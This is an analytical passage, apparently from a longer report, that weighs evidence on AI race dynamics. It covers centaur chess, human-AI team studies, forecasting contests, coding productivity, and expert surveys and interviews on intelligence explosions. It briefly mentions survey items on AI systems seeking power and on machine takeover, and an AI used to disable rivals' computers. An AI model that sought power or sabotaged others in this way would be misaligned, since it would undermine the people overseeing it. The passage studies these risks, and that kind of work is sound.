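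The argument is much weaker for a country that merely buys AI, because it depends on what others are willing to sell or publish.

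## Experiments comparing AI alone with people using AI

Experiments can show whether people with good tools match an AI working alone, at least on particular tasks. Chess has the longest record of such comparisons. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a program during the game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes advanced chess from freestyle chess, in which a team can combine several people and several programs.

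### Chess teams

For a few years, teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, were the strongest chess players in the world. They did better than the best people and the best programs alone in freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 (Shoresh, 2024, *Modeling the Centaur*). Kasparov wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop (essay excerpted in Teeming Multitudes, 2010). Two American amateurs with three computers won the 2005 tournament, although some of their opponents were grandmasters and others had more computing power. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the programs, in a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*.

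The human partner usually contributed little chess judgement. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person's main job was to decide which program to follow when two disagreed. Programs later became so strong that having a person choose stopped helping. The choice began to matter again once there were strong programs with very different designs, but by then another program was making it. In *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern estimates that human help was useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. The end date for chess is uncertain because the tournaments stopped.

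In principle, a weaker player can still help a stronger one. Shoresh paired Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found that the two had high potential to do better together. The difficulty is knowing which one to trust in a given position. Shoresh trained a network with no chess expertise to make that choice, and it did better than an expert.

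A simple calculation suggests why a useful partner can become a burden. Suppose a person checks an AI's yes-or-no answers, catches 80 per cent of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after the person's corrections |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 93.5% |
| 95% | 94.3% |
| 99% | 94.9% |

Once the AI is right more than about 94 per cent of the time, the person makes the answers worse, even though they are no less skilled than before. The person could match the AI by accepting every answer, but would then add nothing.

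People can also learn from programs they can no longer help. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes work from 2025 in which people learned chess concepts that came from an AI and were missing from the record of human games. Once people had learned the concepts, they no longer needed the AI. A follower could likewise keep what it had learned from a leader's AI after losing access to that AI.

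### A review of 106 experiments

Human help has often made results worse outside chess as well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 effect sizes, the combination did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

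MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short when making decisions and showed more promise in creative work. It also reports that combinations were more likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI, which fits the calculation above.

The review uses a strict standard, comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. If a person scores 70 alone, an AI scores 90 alone and the two together score 85, the combination counts as a failure even though the tool raised the person's score by 15 points. AI tools could therefore still be very useful to the people who have them, but the finding counts against the narrower idea that adding a person to a good AI usually improves the result.

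Most of the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's. Later studies have tested newer tools, but many compare people who use AI with people who don't. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, AI coding tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. Neither result shows whether the AI would have done better alone.

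### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor named it as one of the fields in which they expected AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people. They were most confident that AI would not do so when the people worked in teams and used simple automated tools. They said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities consistently too high or too low.

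On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the previous Cup and an AI came third. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck can easily change the order at the top.

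Human forecasters already use AI for research, so the people in the Cup probably had help from AI. The result contradicts the prediction if "trained humans" means the people who enter such contests. But the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the Cup ranks them individually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident in teams.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a separate team of the ten best AI forecasters, both tested by Metaculus. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the AIs so the AIs can't copy them. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the AI team did worse.

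| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either team could be somewhat better. A 20-point gap like the one in 2025 is well outside that range. The spring result was also close, but Metaculus reports that the professionals won 64 per cent of the 99 questions. The average was nearly level because many of the AI team's wins were larger.

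Nine of the ten individual professionals beat every AI in the spring, but only four did in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks the best language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held in its most direct test so far, since the AI team has matched a trained human team but not beaten it. The professionals probably had AI help, because *AI forecasting in 2026* says that human forecasters, including Metaculus's professionals, use language models. Separating their own judgement from that help would require scores from a second team of professionals working without AI.

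This makes the tie hard to interpret. If people are already close to the limit that chance sets, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the two teams should stay level no matter how good AI becomes. But they might also stay level because better models improve the professionals' forecasts, in which case people without AI would fall behind.

Another comparison measures AI against a fixed human standard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Those forecasters could not have used the AI of 2026, which is the moving-target problem Grace described. Good Judgment also said that AI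 had not matched its superforecasters in its work for clients, though the sample was small.

### What equal accuracy leaves out

AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster than similarly accurate forecasts from people. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, about a thousandth of the time. A government could therefore use AI to forecast how a rival would respond to each of a thousand possible moves, which would be impractical with people alone. Any other government with similar AI could do the same.

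Such forecasts would be conditional, though. A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as how a stock market would react to an election result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters. Strategy depends heavily on conditional questions, so a tie on ordinary questions may overstate AI's usefulness in planning against a rival.

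Forecasting contests also show how much a team can gain by using the same AI more skilfully. In autumn 2025, the five best AI forecasters beat the plain versions of their models by 5 to 11 points per question. Their advantage came from software that searched for information and combined several forecasts, among other methods. *AI forecasting in 2026* equates the gain with about nine months of progress in the models themselves. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the forecaster that won the September Cup in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

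A follower a few months behind could catch up this way, as the two amateurs did in 2005, but only until the leader used its own AI equally well. More copies of a weaker AI would not necessarily help. When Wilson took the median forecast of all 274 AIs, which gives poor forecasters the same weight as good ones, the team scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best AIs.

### From more code to more software

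A forecast is complete once someone has chosen a probability, but software passes through several stages before anyone uses it, and people may still be needed at some of them. Two large studies of programmers measured how much of the gain from AI remains at later stages. Both compared programmers using AI with programmers working without it, so neither tested AI alone.

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

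Part of that rise could have other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. They adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. In their main estimate, AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure at the level of use in April 2026. The gain was small at first and grew as developers used the tools more. The company paid for unlimited use of AI, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

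The extra code soon overwhelmed the people who reviewed it. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the company could remove people from a stage without quality falling immediately, but reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain.

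*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined both how much code developers wrote and how much software they released. It covered more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each new user of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

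Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work at later stages, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs start with equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the output of one stage is:

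Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the amount of code that reaches the stage and *H* is the human effort at that stage, both equal to 1 at the start. Doubling the code with the same human effort raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. In the simpler calculation of time saved by a tool, doing half the work instantly would double output.

As long as both projects rely on people at the next stage, a better AI helps the leader even less than in that calculation. If the leader's AI produced ten times as much code as before and the follower's five times as much, the leader's output would be less than 1 per cent higher. The company that He and colleagues studied was already easing this limit by replacing its human reviewers. But the study measured output only as far as the pull request, so the company may have met its target without giving customers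 twice as much useful software.

### Contests with unequal tools

In all the recent studies, people could buy much the same AI. The programmers worked with colleagues towards a common goal. The forecasting teams competed on the same questions, but neither could deceive the other or damage its computers. No experiment has given one side a better AI and let it try to disarm the other.

Freestyle chess came closest to a direct contest with unequal tools, since the amateurs who won in 2005 faced opponents with more computing power. Their victory shows that using computers well can outweigh having more powerful ones. But people could still improve on the moves that programs chose at that time, and a rival that added human judgement to a much stronger AI today might only introduce mistakes.

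Prediction markets are another partial test, because people who bet on events profit at one another's expense. Hindustan Times reports that between June and September 2026 FutureSearch made 6 per cent on an initial $100,000 by betting wherever its AI disagreed with the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical bettor with a good AI would earn, and it reflects the developer's own skill and luck as well as any advantage from the AI. Still, bettors can choose which questions to bet on, so they can profit from an AI that is no better than its rivals on average.

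The forecasting results also cover only short periods, since questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage on questions that take years to resolve, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to check this. The study of 802 developers lasted 28 months, long enough to show that the gains grew with practice, but it did not include AIs working alone.

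## What surveys of machine-learning researchers asked and found

Contests and workplace studies can test only AI that already exists, so several teams have asked AI researchers what will happen after machines match people at every task. The typical answer has hardly changed since 2016. Researchers think AI vastly better than humans is unlikely within two years of that point, but at least as likely as not within thirty. These answers compare machines with people, so they don't show how far one AI project might get ahead of another.

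### The wording

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was preparing *Superintelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years after that, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

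The poll went to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. In total, 170 people answered, including 29 of the most-cited authors.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016, is larger and goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Results from three rounds have been published. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) the 2022 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) the October 2023 round.

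ESPAI uses a stricter definition of HLMI, under which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It covers what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and leaves out tasks such as jury service, for which being human is an advantage in itself. After accepting for the sake of argument that HLMI will exist, or that AI will do nearly all research, respondents answered one of three questions:

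- *Vastly better AI.* How likely is it that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30?
- *Explosive progress.* How likely is it that machine intelligence will dramatically speed up technological improvement worldwide, for example tenfold, within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30?
- *The intelligence-explosion argument.* Some people argue that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years. How likely is this to be broadly correct?

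A note in the 2022 questionnaire defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine could qualify without being more capable than a person. An AI that forecast as well as a superforecaster for a thousandth of the price would arguably meet the standard for that profession, but its owner's forecasts would be no better than those a rival could buy from people.

The two series also use different starting and end points. Müller and Bostrom asked about going from a machine about as good as a typical worker in most professions to one that outdoes every human in most of them. ESPAI asks about going from machines that already beat people at every task to machines that are vastly better in every profession. A difference between their results may come from the wording as much as from any change of opinion.

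ESPAI's definition of HLMI requires the machines to work unaided but doesn't specify whether the human workers have AI tools. Someone who imagined workers with excellent tools would expect HLMI later than someone who imagined today's workers, for the reason Grace gave when she called human-level ability a moving target. The person who imagined today's workers would probably also expect a longer wait between HLMI and AI that was vastly better.

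### The answers

Each cell gives the median answer, with the number of people who answered in brackets. For 2012–13 the number is everyone who took part.

| Question | 2012–13, all groups | 2012–13, most-cited authors | ESPAI 2016 | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far better than humans within 2 years | 10% (170) | 5% (29) | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI far better than humans within 30 years | 75% (170) | 50% (29) | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
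| Explosive progress within 2 years | not asked | not asked | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | not asked | not asked | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Intelligence-explosion argument broadly correct | not asked | not asked | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

The 75 per cent in the first column of results is largely due to who took part. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90 per cent, while the other three groups gave medians between 50 and 60. The conference-goers also had the highest response rate, at 65 per cent compared with 29 per cent for the most-cited authors, so they supplied 72 of the 170 responses. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts. Those 29 gave about the same answers as the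 much larger ESPAI samples did later, so they are the better baseline for judging whether opinion has changed.

The medians hide wide disagreement. In 2016 the middle half of answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent for vastly better AI within two years, and from 5 to 50 per cent for explosive progress within two years. At least a quarter of respondents therefore gave vastly better AI in that time a chance of 1 per cent or less, while another quarter gave it 25 per cent or more. The percentages don't explain why respondents disagreed, but *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about their reasoning.

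When opinions are this spread out, the mean can differ a good deal from the median. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a mean probability of 19 per cent for superintelligence within two years, almost twice the median of 10 per cent, and 62 per cent within thirty years, which is below the median. Someone who doesn't know which experts to trust, and so weights them equally, should use the mean. This makes the case for taking a fast transition seriously rather stronger than the 10 per cent median suggests.

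The median rating of the intelligence-explosion argument is less firm than its three identical entries suggest. Only 51 per cent of respondents in 2016 and 54 per cent in 2022 rated the argument at 41 per cent or higher, and the margin of error on those shares is five or six points. If a handful of the 232 people who answered in 2016 had chosen the next category down, the median would have been 21–40 per cent. Opinion also shifted between 2016 and 2022, although the median stayed the same. The share who called the argument "likely" rose from 17 to 26 per cent, while the share who called it "quite likely", the highest category, fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

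Respondents seem to have given the argument for explosive progress a higher probability than explosive progress itself. Their median probabilities for explosive progress are 20 per cent after two years and 80 per cent after thirty. If the chance per year is constant between those points, the probability after five years is about 31 per cent, which is below the 41–60 per cent that the typical respondent gave the argument. The answers may still be consistent, because the argument is only that feedback *could* speed up progress tenfold, and its five years begin when AI does nearly all research and development, which might happen before machines can do every task.

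### Machines against people

These questions were about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage. Correct answers to them would therefore not settle whether one project could stop its rivals. Two companies could build such AI three months apart, and the first might be unable to use its lead to stop the second. A project could also disable its rivals' computers with an AI that is superhuman at hacking but cannot wire a house.

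The answers bear on the argument indirectly, through the length of the transition, which Bostrom thought mostly determines the number of winners. The median respondent gives a 10 per cent chance to a transition of two years or less. That range covers both an afternoon and 23 months, and a three-month lead over the nearest rival would matter much more in the first case than in the second. The median respondent's probability for a transition of a few weeks is therefore at most 10 per cent, and may be lower.

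Estimating the chance of a dominant project from this result requires numbers that nobody collected. If, for illustration, one project could dominate in half of all fast transitions and in 5 per cent of slow ones, the survey's 10 per cent chance of a fast transition gives an overall chance of about 10 per cent. If those figures are instead 10 per cent and 1 per cent, the overall chance is about 2 per cent, so two readers who accept the same survey result can still reach estimates that differ fivefold.

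The 2012–13 poll did not ask about the gap between projects, which is a little surprising because the invitation told the most-cited authors that Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence*. He and Müller wanted many people to reply and settled on four questions about AI, none of which concerned competition between developers.

The 2023 round has many more questions, and a few come closer:

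- *Seeking power.* Respondents estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not. An AI might take such actions and fail, and the question leaves open whose power it would reduce.
- *Concentrated power and wealth.* Seventy-three per cent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same about AI worsening inequality by benefiting certain individuals. Both concern unequal power among people. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, concern also mixes how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.
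- *The preferred speed of progress.* Respondents said what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The instructions were to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally", which removes the very thing that a race would change.

Grace and colleagues asked when 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible for AI. They counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", so these forecasts are about the leading laboratory or one close to it. They did not ask when a second or a tenth laboratory could do the same. That question, or one about when an open-weight model could do the task, would have produced an estimate of lead time.

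Other survey questions were about what drives AI progress. In 2022 the median respondent thought that halving the whole field's funding over the previous decade would have reduced progress by 35 per cent, and that halving research effort would have reduced it by 25 per cent. The median estimate was a 60 per cent reduction if the price of computing had fallen much less. These estimates are for changes that affect every laboratory at once. A single project with half the money could still read what the others published, so it would presumably be slowed less. The high figure for computing fits the view that chips are hard to replace with ideas.

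Surveys had left out the question of rivals long before ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom quote the AI researcher Donald Michie's 1973 description of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. The poll included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, and most of the rest considered it substantial.

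### Who answered

Of the 18,459 researchers whom Grace and colleagues reached in 2023, 2,778 (15 per cent) took part. The response rate was 17 per cent in 2022 and 21 per cent in 2016. With so few replies, the results could in principle be far from the view of the whole field, depending on why the others did not take part.

Müller and Bostrom had already met people who refused on principle to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticising AI, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether non-respondents held different views, they picked 28 at random and pressed them by email, and three answered. The two from the group of most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than that group's original respondents had. This is the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom feared, but three people are far too few to show whether non-respondents' views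 differed.

For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part. They paid respondents $50, sent repeated reminders and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people in industry replied at 61 per cent of the overall rate, women at 66 per cent, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69 per cent, and people in Asia at 84 per cent.

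Underrepresentation of industry researchers matters most, because AI companies use models that outsiders have not seen, but its effect is probably modest. If a quarter of the people invited worked in industry, they would have made up about 15 per cent of respondents. If their average answer on vastly better AI were 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, full representation would raise the overall average by about two points. This calculation corrects for where people work, but not for any tendency of people with particular opinions to reply, whatever their job.

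In October 2025 Grace answered critics of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She reported that 95 per cent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and that on average 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The numbers in the table are small because each person received a random selection of questions, to keep the survey short, and not because people skipped the questions about an intelligence explosion. Some people do decline because of their views. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who did so mentioned wanting to prevent consequences that they expected from such research.

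Much of the FAQ defends a different result, the median estimate of a 5 per cent or greater chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot explain it. Grace does not report the same check for the question about the speed of the transition after HLMI. People who had read Bostrom might well answer that question differently from people new to the idea.

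Grace also wrote that a fourth round took place in 2024 and that its results were coming soon. The 2023 round still appears to be the latest with published results. Its respondents had seen GPT-4 but no reasoning models, and probably few of them imagined that AI would be writing most of a leading company's code within three years.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

ESPAI includes a second way of asking when machines will surpass people. Some respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, meaning machines that are better and cheaper than people at every *task*. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning machines that are better and cheaper in every *occupation*. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation an even chance by 2116, although the dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of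 tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. The people asked about occupations first had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the definition covers only what is feasible.

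Another change of format makes a large difference to the answers within each question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10, 50 or 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. An even chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, although the two formats should lead to the same forecast.

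*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts. In its tables of raw responses, people asked about fixed numbers of years gave a median chance of 50 per cent that machines would do every task within 40 years, but only 10 per cent that they would do every occupation within 50 years.

Adamczewski addressed this by treating the task and occupation questions as two versions of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, which Grace and colleagues had used, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. His pooled estimate gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving chances from 1 to 60 per cent for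 2048.

People reading about the survey have mostly seen the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. Something similar may have happened in a dispute over the 2012–13 poll. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tested its findings by asking Fellows of a leading AI association whether superintelligence would arrive within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* points out that his results look like Müller and Bostrom's if one uses the dates by which their respondents were 90 per cent sure.

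Adamczewski examined only the timing questions, so nobody has measured how much the wording affects the 10 and 60 per cent figures for vastly better AI. But the question behind those figures has both features that led to later dates in other questions. It asks about "professions" rather than tasks, and it fixes the years and asks for a probability.

A rough estimate of the format's possible effect assumes that fixed probabilities would again have halved the waiting times. The 10 per cent chance would then come after one year instead of two, and the 60 per cent chance after 15 years instead of 30. With a constant chance per year from the first year onwards, the probability would be about 15 per cent within two years and 83 per cent within thirty. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so these figures are not better estimates, but they indicate how much the answers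 could depend on the form of the question.

The answers about professions are also hard to reconcile. In the combined forecasts, machines are better at every task in 2047 and better in every occupation in 2116, so someone who agreed with both would expect the move from tasks to occupations to take 69 years. Yet the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be *vastly* better at all professions within 30 years of being better at every task. Different people answered the two sets of questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so the answers should fit together better.

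The forecasts seem to reflect background as much as expertise. In 2016, where researchers had taken their first degree predicted when they expected HLMI, but their number of citations and length of career did not. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

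### The record so far

Respondents have revised some of their forecasts a good deal. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within 43 years, or by about 2059. By 2023 the estimate had fallen to 22 years, or about 2045.

The 2023 list also included solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The combined forecast gave this an even chance of happening within 27 years, by about 2050, which was later than for any other task. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of success within the first three years is about 7 per cent, so even a very early success would not by itself refute the forecast.

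Forecasts about AI research matter more for an intelligence explosion, and they look too slow. In 2023 respondents gave an even chance that within 19 years AI would carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. By August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was completing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The measures differ, and much of that work may be easier than a publishable study, but it is hard to believe that AI will need until 2042 to produce one.

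In 2016 researchers expected the complete automation of their own job to take even longer. The median was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied, although the same survey's estimate for machines that could do *every* task, including AI research, was 45 years. Someone who thinks AI research will be among the last jobs to be automated has little reason to expect a feedback loop soon after HLMI, let alone before it. The 2023 respondents expected this job to be automated earlier than the 2016 respondents had, but their median for vastly better AI within two years did not change.

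Specialists on other panels have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33 per cent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

The errors have not all been in the same direction, however. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. In 2016, for instance, respondents gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within 5.6 years, or by early 2022. This had still not happened by late 2023. Researchers may have been too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic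 about AI research.

### Which way the figures might be wrong

None of these mistakes applies directly to the 10 and 60 per cent figures, because respondents had to assume that HLMI had arrived, whenever that was, and say how quickly AI would improve afterwards. Their answers also seem to be independent of the forecast dates. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected arrival of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but every median in the table stayed the same.

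If researchers underestimate how fast AI improves in general, though, they probably also underestimate how fast it would improve after HLMI, which would make both figures too low. The fixed-years format and the mention of professions would also make them too low, if they have the same effect here as they had on the dates. Some respondents may also have overlooked the allowance for machines that are merely "vastly cheaper" and answered only about ability, which would lower the figures too.

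The slow progress of robots, by contrast, could mean that the 60 per cent is too high, even if the respondents badly underestimated AI's progress in research and programming. To count as vastly better at *all* professions, AI has to be vastly better at the one that is hardest to automate. If that is electrical wiring or surgery, AI could improve explosively in software and still need decades to meet the standard.

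The evidence therefore favours higher figures for mental work, including the research that improves AI, but does not show whether the figures for all professions are too high or too low. Nobody can check them directly until HLMI exists. They are also a poor guide to when a race between projects would be most dangerous, because the two years begin only when machines can do every task. In 2023 respondents estimated that an AI able to wire a new house was 17 years away. If AI takes over AI research long before then, the leading project could gain its largest advantage and lose it again before the two years begin.

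## What interviews and forecasting panels have added since 2025

The latest published ESPAI answers date from 2023 and consist mostly of numbers. Two newer methods fill some of the gaps. In long interviews, researchers can explain the reasons for their forecasts, and the organizers of a standing panel can ask the same people new questions as AI changes.

### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 people, of whom 14 per cent took part, about the same share as in the 2023 ESPAI round. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), and eight through workshops at two leading machine-learning conferences. The other ten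 came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Field and colleagues had asked those participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

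People recruited this way are more likely than a typical machine-learning author to have thought about automated AI research and to consider it important. Twenty of the 25 called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the share in the whole field could be much lower.

The participants disagreed mainly about how hard the remaining steps would be. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical about explosive growth. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even people with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility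 of recursive self-improvement.

The interviewees also had theories about why the two groups disagreed. A former company researcher attributed the disagreement to experience inside the companies, where people had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Others pointed out that people who believe in an intelligence explosion tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies have reasons to exaggerate to investors. The company researchers may therefore be better informed, or they may have already believed in it before they joined, and 25 interviews aren't enough to tell which.

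A much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), found no such split. In its first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Only 7.8 per cent of the comparisons between groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. But only 20 of the 76 members of LEAP's industry group worked for one of five leading AI companies, so a difference between those companies and universities could be hard to see.

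One professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that people in China thought an intelligence explosion was years away or impossible, and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from applications. If this were true of the companies, an American leader's closest foreign rivals would not be trying as hard to automate research. But this is one person's impression from 2025, and competitors could change their plans quickly once they saw the leader's progress.

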